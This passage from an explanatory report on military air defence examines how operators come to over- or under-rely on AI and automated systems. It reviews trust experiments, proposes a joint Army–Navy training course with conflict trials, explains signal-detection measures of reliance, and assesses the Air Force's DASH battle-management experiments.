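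Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five had apparently looked at the readings without taking them in. An instructor who checks only that a trainee opened the right window may pass someone who did not take in what it showed. Having trainees say the readings aloud would catch some of these cases.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reports that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well as novices. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Early experience of failure cut the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%. That is a large improvement, but a command would still need its conflict rule.

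### Feedback after every choice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how an adviser's record affects how much people rely on it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than an exact scale model of the Earth, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

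Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

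| Experiment | Adviser right every time so far | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feedback, participants unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. No feedback, participants unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Feedback, participants confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. No feedback, participants confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. Feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

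People relied more on better AI advisers only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, as the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. The first two experiments used different students at different times, so in the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned which of the 420 students got feedback and found the same pattern.

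People who received no feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its true answers 81% of the time and its false ones 48% of the time. But nobody confirmed that they had been right to reject its false answers, and their trust in the adviser did not change.

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line statement of the supposedly correct answer, which resembles a label on a radar screen more than a conversation does. With feedback, 25% followed this hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6% did if earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Feedback therefore seems to matter for one-line answers as well as for persuasive text.

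Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers, by contrast, could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, because they used agreement with their own judgment as a guide. Jones and colleagues largely removed that guide by choosing the first four questions so that participants were wrong on exactly half of them and the adviser agreed with them on exactly half. Agreement would be a better guide for an operator whose judgment is usually sound than it was for the students in that study, provided that her errors differ from those of her own system.

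The experiments also show how feedback can backfire. In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong, but 67% of participants who had received feedback confirming its perfect record followed it, compared with 38% of those who had seen the same record without feedback. Four confirmed successes had taught participants to trust the source but not to spot its first error. In the first experiment, accuracy on the final question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. A training day on which the Army system is always right and instructors confirm every label could strengthen the captain's default trust instead of correcting it.

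Trust in the AI also started high. In the fourth experiment, its answer prevailed in 83% of the first disagreements, before it had any record. A poor record then lowered trust more clearly than a perfect record raised it, although one exploratory comparison found some gain from a perfect record. Human advisers benefited very little from being right. But they were untrained participants who often defended correct answers badly, so the result may not apply to a sailor who knows her radar.

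Participants in the study received four pieces of feedback on general-knowledge questions, which is very different from spending a career with one radar system. The study is still the best evidence here that repeated use alone does not calibrate reliance on AI.

### Why combat and exercises teach so little

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory can be late, depend on many causes at once, or be missing altogether. Air defence has all of these problems. Crews often never learn who was flying an aircraft that turned away, and after a shootdown investigators may need months to establish what each system showed. A planning staff gets even less feedback, because nobody finds out how the plan it rejected would have gone.

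Exercises could do better because the instructors know what every aircraft is. But if an exercise feeds both services' consoles from one scenario file without adding errors, the consoles will always agree. The debrief may also cover whether the force defended the port but not which screen was right at 10:42.

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) argues that troops should learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses as they learn a colleague's, by working with prototypes repeatedly in realistic exercises. He prefers this to having the AI explain itself, since in experiments explanations have made people defer to AI without making the team more accurate. Repetition is a good idea, but participants in the second of Jones and colleagues' experiments learned nothing useful about the adviser from five conversations without feedback, so exercises would also need to show troops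 the correct answers.

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, has likewise called simulations and exercises the key to trust between operators and the semi-autonomous jets that are to fly beside piloted ones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Whether more trust is good depends on how well the aircraft performs. A simulation in which the aircraft never fails would raise trust even if the real aircraft were unreliable.

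### Reliability that varies

Instructors can vary how often a system is right, for example from 95% in one session to 70% in the next, to keep trainees from settling into a routine. Bahner and colleagues cite several experiments in which highly and consistently reliable automation made people complacent. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people worked with an AI that was right half the time. They went with its answer in 74% of their first disagreements with it, but in only 55% of the final ones, after they had received feedback on its answers.

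Varying a system's accuracy during training can easily produce general suspicion. A trainee who gets used to a system that is right 70% of the time may reject labels she should accept when she goes on watch with one that is right 95% of the time. The method works better if the changes in accuracy go with something she can see, because otherwise she can learn only to be wary. Suppose the Navy system is right 95% of the time while its data link is up and 70% of the time when jamming interrupts it. A trainee who sees both conditions, with feedback, can learn to check the link first.

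### Recording a judgment and answering for it

Writing down an answer before seeing a system's output should make it harder to drift towards that output, but it doesn't always prevent it. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments wrote down an answer first, and in the first experiment 79% still switched to the adviser's answer on the final question. Across the four experiments, how well people resisted the AI depended on what they knew. Among people who were 50% confident, the AI persuaded about 82% of those who were right and 83% of those who were wrong. Among people who were 90% confident, it persuaded about 60% of those who were right and 77% of those who were wrong.

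Recording a judgment is therefore most useful after trainees have learned the subject well enough for their confidence to be informative. It is also easier in training than on watch, because instructors can hide both systems' labels and show only the aircraft's movements. The captain might write "friendly, 60%", and the debrief would show how often she was right when she said 60%.

Accountability works in a similar way, since people who expect to justify a decision tend to check more before making it, but the evidence is mixed. In one simulator study, making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick later found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when held accountable for accuracy or overall performance.

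Instructors' assessments affect how trainees make decisions. Praising speed will produce fast decisions, and criticising only missed enemies will teach trainees to fire in doubtful cases. In a fairer exercise, the captain explains to an Army and a Navy instructor which evidence she used, before anyone reveals what the aircraft was. The instructors can then credit a sound decision that turned out badly and give no credit for a lucky guess.

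### Challenge between crew members and the Navy's research

Crew members have to know what their colleagues are relying on and must have practised interrupting them. Putting a second person at the console is not enough. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, and aboard USS Gettysburg, people who could have objected did not do so in time.

The Vincennes shootdown led the Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which ran through most of the 1990s. Its researchers studied the teams in a ship's combat information centre, the room where sailors assess radar contacts. Three of the methods they developed apply to conflicts between systems.

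Critical-thinking training teaches officers to treat an assessment as a story that has to explain all the evidence. They build the story, look for evidence that conflicts with it, list the assumptions they need to explain the conflict away, and plan for the possibility that the story is false. In one drill, the instructor claims that an infallible crystal ball shows the officer's assessment is wrong, and the officer must find another explanation for the same evidence.

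In the Vincennes case, the drill would tell the operator that the aircraft is not an F-14 and ask him to explain the Mode II reply. A good explanation would be that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator could then check which area the console was receiving replies from. The drill would tell the captain that the aircraft is friendly and ask him to explain why it did not answer.

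In tests with naval officers, those who had taken this training found more evidence against their own assessments and thought of more alternatives. This does not show that they would make fewer wrong decisions with live weapons. An inventive officer can explain away almost anything, so instructors teach trainees to drop a story once it needs too many assumptions. The full exercise takes minutes, so if the captain had less than one minute, she could ask herself only the crystal-ball question.

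**Cross-training** teaches crew members one another's jobs, through explanation, observation or a temporary exchange of seats, to help them anticipate what a colleague needs to know. In laboratory studies of small teams, people who had cross-trained tended to volunteer more information. Later studies have had less consistent results. After an hour in a colleague's seat, someone may also think she knows a system better than she does.

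In **guided self-correction**, the team debriefs by reviewing its own performance instead of listening to an instructor's verdict. The review follows fixed headings, including how members passed information, how clearly they spoke, and whether they backed one another up. This gives a junior sailor a regular occasion to say "I had the altitude and didn't tell you." The method depends heavily on the leader, who has to admit mistakes first. It cannot reveal an error that nobody on the team noticed, so somebody still has to supply the correct labels.

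Most of this research involved crews from a single service who shared one set of equipment. It is still unclear whether the methods would transfer to an Army captain and a Navy petty officer whose systems disagree.

### A three-day course for two services

These methods could fit into a 20-hour course for six Army and six Navy trainees. The course is an untested illustration that uses the invented systems from the earlier calculations, System A for the Army and System B for the Navy. The hours and numbers of trials are guesses about what would be practical.

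| Part | Hours | What trainees do |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation | 4 | After an hour's instruction, identify 60 aircraft on the other service's system, with the answer after each |
| Exchange of consoles | 2 | Sit at the other service's console and answer 20 calls about its tracks |
| Conflict trials | 4 | Decide 80 conflicts alone, with both screens and the answer after each |
| Mixed crews | 4 | Decide 40 conflicts in pairs, one trainee from each service |
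| Realistic watch | 2 | Assess 200 aircraft, of which about 2% are hostile |
| Watch with a fault | 2 | Assess another 200 while one system develops a fault that instructors announce late |
| Debriefs | 2 | Compare their choices with each system's record |

During familiarisation, trainees should see every kind of failure the system has in service, because the Berlin students learned only about the kind they had experienced. In the exchange of consoles, the captain takes the place of the sailor she would call from the port. Someone asks her, "Same aircraft, and tracked continuously since its reply?" She learns how long it takes to look up the answer and how easy it is to say yes too soon.

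A conflict trial lasts about three minutes, with one minute to decide, one for the answer and one to set up the next. Instructors arrange the 80 trials as follows.

| Screens | Aircraft hostile | Aircraft friendly |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile, B friendly | 20 trials, A right | 20 trials, B right |
| A friendly, B hostile | 20 trials, B right | 20 trials, A right |

A trainee who always follows the Army system, always follows the Navy system, or always answers "friendly" gets 40 right. To do better, she has to use evidence about the specific case, such as the age of the IFF reply or a gap in the ship's tracking. Each trial must include such evidence where a trainee could find it within a minute. Otherwise she can only guess, and she won't learn anything from the feedback.

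In mixed crews, the two trainees first write down separate judgments without speaking. If the judgments differ, each trainee has to state one piece of evidence and ask for one action, such as "The ship lost it for two minutes. Challenge it again." They then decide together. Each pair should also do some trials in which the senior member has secret instructions to insist on the wrong answer, so that the junior member has to challenge more than once.

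Forty minutes into the last watch, instructors stop System B from attaching IFF replies to the right tracks, and they announce the fault 20 minutes later. At 100 aircraft an hour, the crew will have assessed about 33 in those 20 minutes. The crew then has to work out which of those assessments depended on a missing reply and challenge those aircraft again, while new ones keep arriving. The watch on Gettysburg was never told about its fault, so a harder version would leave the crew to find the fault itself.

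### Correcting for the equal halves

The conflict trials are fair to both systems but misrepresent conditions at the port. Half the disputed aircraft in the trials are hostile, compared with only 2% at the port. If Systems A and B behave there as in the earlier calculation, 10,000 aircraft would produce these conflicts.

| Screens | Conflicts | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile, B friendly | 460 | 19 (4%) | 441 (96%) |
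| A friendly, B hostile | 940 | 931 (99%) | 9 (1%) |

The debrief should show trainees this table beside the record from the trials. A single accuracy figure for each system would mislead them, because System A is right in 950 of the 1,400 conflicts (68%), yet its "hostile" label is almost always wrong when System B disagrees. In both rows the "friendly" label is usually right because most aircraft are friendly.

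Trainees could respond by calling everything friendly, and would then miss every hostile aircraft. They need the skill from the equal halves and the expectation from the real rates. A worked example can join the two. Suppose hostile aircraft speed up after a radio warning four times as often as friendly ones do, and the disputed aircraft speeds up. In the conflict trials, where the odds start at 1 to 1, the chance that it is hostile rises to 80%. At the port, with A showing "hostile" and B "friendly", the odds start at 19 to 441:

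19/441 × 4 = 0.172, a 14.7% chance of a hostile

That is below the commander's 20% threshold for firing. The same clue deserves the same weight in both places but leads to different advice.

The realistic watch comes next because arithmetic alone may not undo the habit trainees formed over 120 conflicts in which instructors made hostile aircraft common. Its 200 aircraft should produce about 28 conflicts, nearly all over friendly aircraft. In a little over half of such watches, none of the conflicts would involve a hostile aircraft, so trainees could not learn to recognise one from realistic watches alone. Instructors should tell trainees beforehand that the rate of hostile aircraft will change, as an intelligence briefing would, and that an attack would change it again.

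### Consoles, hours and what the services plan

Twelve trainees would spend a combined 240 hours on this course, and their commands would have to cover their watches for three days. Simulator time may be the tighter limit. Each trainee needs two screens during the conflict trials and one during the other practical parts, for a total of 264 console-hours, or 22 hours on 12 consoles.

The conflict trials could use recorded screens on ordinary computers, since the Berlin group ran its simulation on PCs. That would save 96 console-hours and cut simulator time to 14 hours. If a command could spare each trainee only half a day, the conflict trials with feedback would be the part to keep. However, trainees would get less practice navigating the other service's real console, so they might still misread it under pressure.

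Current plans mostly aim at more general skills. The Department of the Air Force intends to give everyone a basic understanding of AI, according to Collins (2026), in *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force*. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops, buys and maintains the service's equipment, has a plan dated 1 September 2026 with a training phase of certification programmes, mentoring for leaders and career tracks for data and AI staff. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* adds that the command must finish each phase before it starts the next. The training is unlikely to begin before spring 2027 because it follows an inventory that will take about six months and then an organising phase.

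Materiel Command's plan is reasonable for people who buy and manage AI, but the command does not run watches at a port. The captain would not learn from a certificate in AI when the Navy's label is likely to be wrong. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote in September that getting Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort, like trust, is a poor goal for training if the agents disagree, because an operator can be comfortable with the wrong one.

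A joint command could start without waiting for these plans by turning the resolved cases in its log of disagreements into conflict trials. Materiel Command's plan includes a way to collect lessons learned, and other commands could share these cases in a similar way. Ten trials a month would take half an hour, though no experiment described here shows how often crews need a refresher. Instructors would have to replace the old trials after a software update, or they would train operators to expect errors the system no longer makes.

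## Measuring whether the training worked

A command that sends 12 trainees on the three-day course needs to find out whether they choose better afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Interventions improved reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all the participants were novices, so trained crews may respond differently.

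### Trust ratings and overall accuracy

The easiest test is a questionnaire in which instructors could ask the captain, before and after the course, to rate her trust in the Army system from 1 to 7. But trust is an attitude, and it may not match reliance, which is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system she doesn't much trust, and Skitka's students underrated an aid that they followed too readily. A change in the rating is also hard to interpret. If it falls from 6 to 4, the captain may have learned which Army labels to doubt, or she may now doubt all of them.

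Overall accuracy is a better measure because it records what people do. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers skip over-reliance and under-reliance and ask only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. That comparison suits a command deciding whether to buy the AI, but it is less useful for judging a course because the result depends on the mix of trials. If the familiar system is right in 36 of 40 test conflicts, a crew that follows it blindly scores 90%.

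If both screens show "hostile" and the crew answers "hostile", an observer can't tell which screen the crew trusted. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) similarly notes that, with a single adviser, nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice. The test therefore has to score trials in which the systems disagree, separating those where the familiar system was right from those where it was wrong.

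### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose an Army crew takes a test of 40 conflict trials. System A, the Army system the crew knows best, is right in 20 and wrong in 20. Each group of 20 has ten hostile and ten friendly aircraft, the same balance as in the course's conflict trials. Instructors withhold the answers until the end so the crew doesn't learn from the test.

Before training, the crew follows System A in 18 of the 20 trials in which A is right and in 14 of the 20 in which it is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, turns these counts into two scores. Sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the crew distinguishes A's right labels from its wrong ones. Response bias, or c, measures how readily the crew follows A overall.

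- H = the share of trials in which the crew follows A when A is right
- F = the share of trials in which the crew follows A when A is wrong
- d' = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.52 and 90% gives 1.28. Shares below half give negative numbers, so 30% gives −0.52. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion. For the crew before training:

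- d' = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76
- c = −½ × (1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90

A d' of zero would mean the crew followed A equally often whether A was right or wrong. A negative c means the crew leans towards following A, and a positive c towards rejecting it. The table adds two possible results after training, one from a good course and one from a course that teaches only distrust.

| Crew | Follows A when A is right | Follows A when A is wrong | Correct choices | d' | c |
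|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| After good training | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 31 of 40 (78%) | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| After training in distrust | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The course in distrust makes the crew more suspicious but hardly any better at telling A's correct labels from its wrong ones, since its d' barely moves. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, which on its own would look like a modest success. The number of wrong labels the crew follows falls from 14 to 6, the same as after the good course, which on its own would look even better. But the crew now also rejects eight of A's 20 correct labels. A crew with no bias either way would get about 65% of each kind of trial right with a d' of 0.76, and about 78% with a d' of 1.56.

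More suspicion could help or hurt, depending on the conflicts the crew later meets. If A is right in only 20% of them, the course in distrust raises the crew's accuracy from 42% to 68%. If A is right in 80%, the same course lowers it from 78% to 62%. The good course helps in both cases, and a higher d' is useful whatever the mix of conflicts. The best value of c, however, depends on how often A is right in real conflicts and how harmful each error is, so it isn't always zero.

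Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to explain why people gained so little from AI advice that contradicted them. They concluded that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also followed too little of it. With their averages of 34% for H and 20% for F, the formulas above give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so participants leaned strongly towards their own first answers. The invented Army crew has the opposite bias before training and would need a different correction.

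*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar division between losses from relying on the AI too much or too little and losses from failing to tell the available signals apart. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which proposes drills to test whether people depend too heavily on AI, suggests that a single metric for over-reliance and under-reliance would be ideal. A single metric would be easier to report, but an instructor who had only that number wouldn't know whether to teach the crew to read the evidence or to correct its tendency to trust the AI too much or too little.

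Both formulas assume that the strength of the evidence, as it appears to the crew, follows a normal curve with the same spread whether A is right or wrong. That may not hold for radar tracks. Test reports should therefore always include the raw counts, which don't depend on that assumption.

### How much 40 trials can show

Twenty trials of each kind is a small sample. A crew that follows wrong labels in 14 of 20 trials has a measured rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. For 6 of 20, the interval is about 15% to 52%. Over many tests, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the crew's true long-run rate.

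The fall from 14 to 6 is still larger than luck would usually produce, but it happens after both courses, so it doesn't indicate which one the crew took. The rise in d' can indicate this, but it is much less certain. For one crew, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 2.1 for the rise of 0.80, so a single crew's scores are compatible with no gain in discrimination.

Testing 12 crews with the same scores would narrow the interval for the average change to about 0.4 to 1.2, if the crews differed only by chance. Real crews differ in other ways too, so an analyst should calculate the change for each crew and base the interval on how much those changes vary. Hundreds of extra trials with one crew would give a precise figure for that crew but wouldn't show how much other crews change.

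The analyst should calculate d' for each crew and then take the average, because adding the crews' counts together first can distort the result. Suppose one crew follows A in 18 of 20 trials when it is right and 14 of 20 when it is wrong, and a more sceptical crew follows it in 6 of 20 and 2 of 20. Each crew has a d' of 0.76, but their combined counts, 24 of 40 and 16 of 40, give a d' of only 0.51.

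If a crew follows A in all 20 trials of one kind, the calculation fails because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a trial to each count and one to each total, which turns 20 of 20 into 20.5 of 21. The analyst should do this for every crew, both before and after training, because adjusting only some results would create differences between them.

### Comparison groups, new scenarios and a later retest

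Crews often do better on a second test because they have already taken the first. To separate this gain from the effect of the course, the command needs a comparison group that takes both tests but spends the time between them on ordinary practice. It should assign crews to the two groups at random. If it sends its worst crews on the course instead, some will improve anyway, because a very bad first score is usually partly bad luck. The comparison crews can take the course once the testing is over, so nobody has to miss it.

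Suppose d' rises by 0.80 in the trained crews and by 0.30 in the comparison crews. The course's estimated effect is then 0.50. With 12 crews in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.5 either way, so the command couldn't quite rule out that the course had no effect. A joint command may not have 24 crews to test, but several commands could run the same test and combine their results.

The second test needs scenarios that the crews haven't seen, or it will partly measure memory. Instructors can write two sets of 40 scenarios and give half the crews the first set before training and the second set afterwards, reversing the order for the other half. If one set is easier, the difference cancels out. The new scenarios should also include a kind of failure that the course didn't cover, scored separately, to show whether the lesson carries over.

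A test on the last afternoon of training can't show how long the learning lasts, and the Berlin experiments were too short to show this either. The command should test the crews again after, say, three months, using a third set of scenarios and recording how much refresher training each crew has had. If d' has fallen back but c has not, the crews are still suspicious but have become worse at telling when suspicion is warranted.

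The analyst should also time every trial, from when the second label appears until the crew gives its advice. The average time isn't enough, because a crew that usually takes 20 seconds but occasionally takes 90 will sometimes be too late at the port. The analyst should report how many times the advice arrived within the time limit, separately for trials in which the familiar system was right and trials in which it was wrong.

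### What the Air Force's DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force already runs experiments that compare staff with and without AI. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, are two-week events in Las Vegas. Software companies and a team of military programmers build AI tools, which are tried in simulations by battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, combined several of the tools.

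The results below come mainly from accounts by the Air Force's own public affairs staff.

| Event | Operators | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | US and Canadian | Average decision time fell to about a seventh | Machines' errors on a par with humans' |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | US Air Force | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Software's accuracy on a par with humans' |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | 97% of the best tools' plans viable, against 48% of humans' |
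| MASH, May 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force | One captain reported five or six tasks in the time of one | No rate published |
| DASH, July 2026 | US Air Force and Space Force | No figure published | No rate published |

The first experiment had the most clearly described comparison. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario without the new tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with them. Using new scenarios was a good choice, for the reason given above. But the crews always worked without the tools first, and Henley mentions no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, though probably not most of it.

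The published speeds for DASH 2 don't match. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general said the software took about eight seconds to generate options and the operators about 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the colonel in charge said recommendations were "sixteen-fold faster". The figures may refer to different tasks. A crew also needs time to choose an option after the software lists them, and a battle manager needs longer to check a long list. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

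Some of the options were bad. The general said the software had proposed infrared-guided weapons without allowing for cloud. According to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. These figures measure the software's accuracy. Judging the operators' reliance on it would also require the Air Force to publish how often operators accepted invalid recommendations and how often they rejected valid ones.

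The same gap makes the account of DASH 3 hard to interpret. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that operators' trust in AI rose steadily during the event, and quotes a lieutenant who had begun as a sceptic. Growing trust was reasonable if the tools were as good as the figures suggest, although the 97% figure is for the best of the tools and the 48% figure is for typical human performance. The account doesn't show whether operators learned to spot the plans that wouldn't work.

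The DASH 2 simulations included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and space systems, and a staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor his mind "automatically goes" to familiar options such as the RC-135, an Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job with less risk. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. This is one person's account, and it concerns which equipment to send rather than which output to believe, but conflict trials would measure the same habit of defaulting to the familiar.

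None of the published accounts reports a score for how operators handled conflicts between companies' systems. Such conflicts had little chance to arise at MASH because the companies' tools did different jobs. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, each simulation linked three companies' tools in sequence. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third built full plans. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that operators also saw one common interface whichever company's software was running. That makes the tools easier to use, but it may also keep operators from learning which company's tool tends to be wrong.

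The July 2026 event came closer to a suitable test. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and government-owned software called an orchestrator let competing companies' applications run in one system. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that operators and companies could see performance figures for each trial as it happened. With that equipment, the Air Force could give two applications the same question, find the cases where they disagree, and record which answer the crew follows. Someone would still have to establish the right answer beforehand. The laboratory that studied the operators may have collected more data than the press accounts include.

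Allied and joint events could include conflict trials too. Four allied nations observed MASH. Bold Quest, a series of exercises that the US Joint Staff runs with allies, has long dealt with telling friend from enemy, and NATO's annual CWIX event tests whether members' systems can exchange data. If two systems pass an exchange test, a label from one can reach the other's screen. A conflict trial would then have a crew choose between two conflicting labels on that screen.

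### Signs of a misleading result

Crews may recognise the staged conflicts. If instructors gather behind the console whenever one is due, the crew will check the evidence more carefully than on an ordinary watch, and its d' will be too high. An accidental detail that reveals the answer, such as a simulated airliner that always enters from the same corner, will also inflate d'. Instructors should scatter the conflicts among many ordinary tracks and ask the crews afterwards which ones they thought were staged. They can also run unannounced trials during a normal exercise. If a crew does much worse on those, instructors should rely on the unannounced score.

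Instructors may favour one service's system, perhaps without meaning to. An Army instructor who writes all the scenarios may put the evidence for the Army's label in plain view and the evidence for the Navy's three menus deep. The best way to detect this is to give Army and Navy crews the same trials. If Army crews follow the Army's system in 32 of 40 conflicts and Navy crews follow it in 14, familiarity is a likely explanation. If both follow it in 32, the scenarios or the displays probably favour it, and a course meant to reduce default trust would address the wrong problem.

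A gain in accuracy can also hide slower decisions. Suppose the crew makes 31 correct choices after the good course, up from 24, but nine of the 31 come after the time limit in the port's conflict rule. The commander can use only 22 of them, which is fewer than before the course if all 24 earlier choices were on time. The crew has learned to find the right evidence but needs practice finding it faster.

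Finally, a software update can make good scores obsolete. Operators who have learned to expect three bad recommendations in ten will reject too many good ones after a fix like the one suggested in DASH 2. Each score, like the conflict rule, should therefore list the version numbers of both systems. After an update, technicians can run the recorded radar data from the old trials through the new software. If the labels change in more than a few trials, the crews need new trials and a new test.
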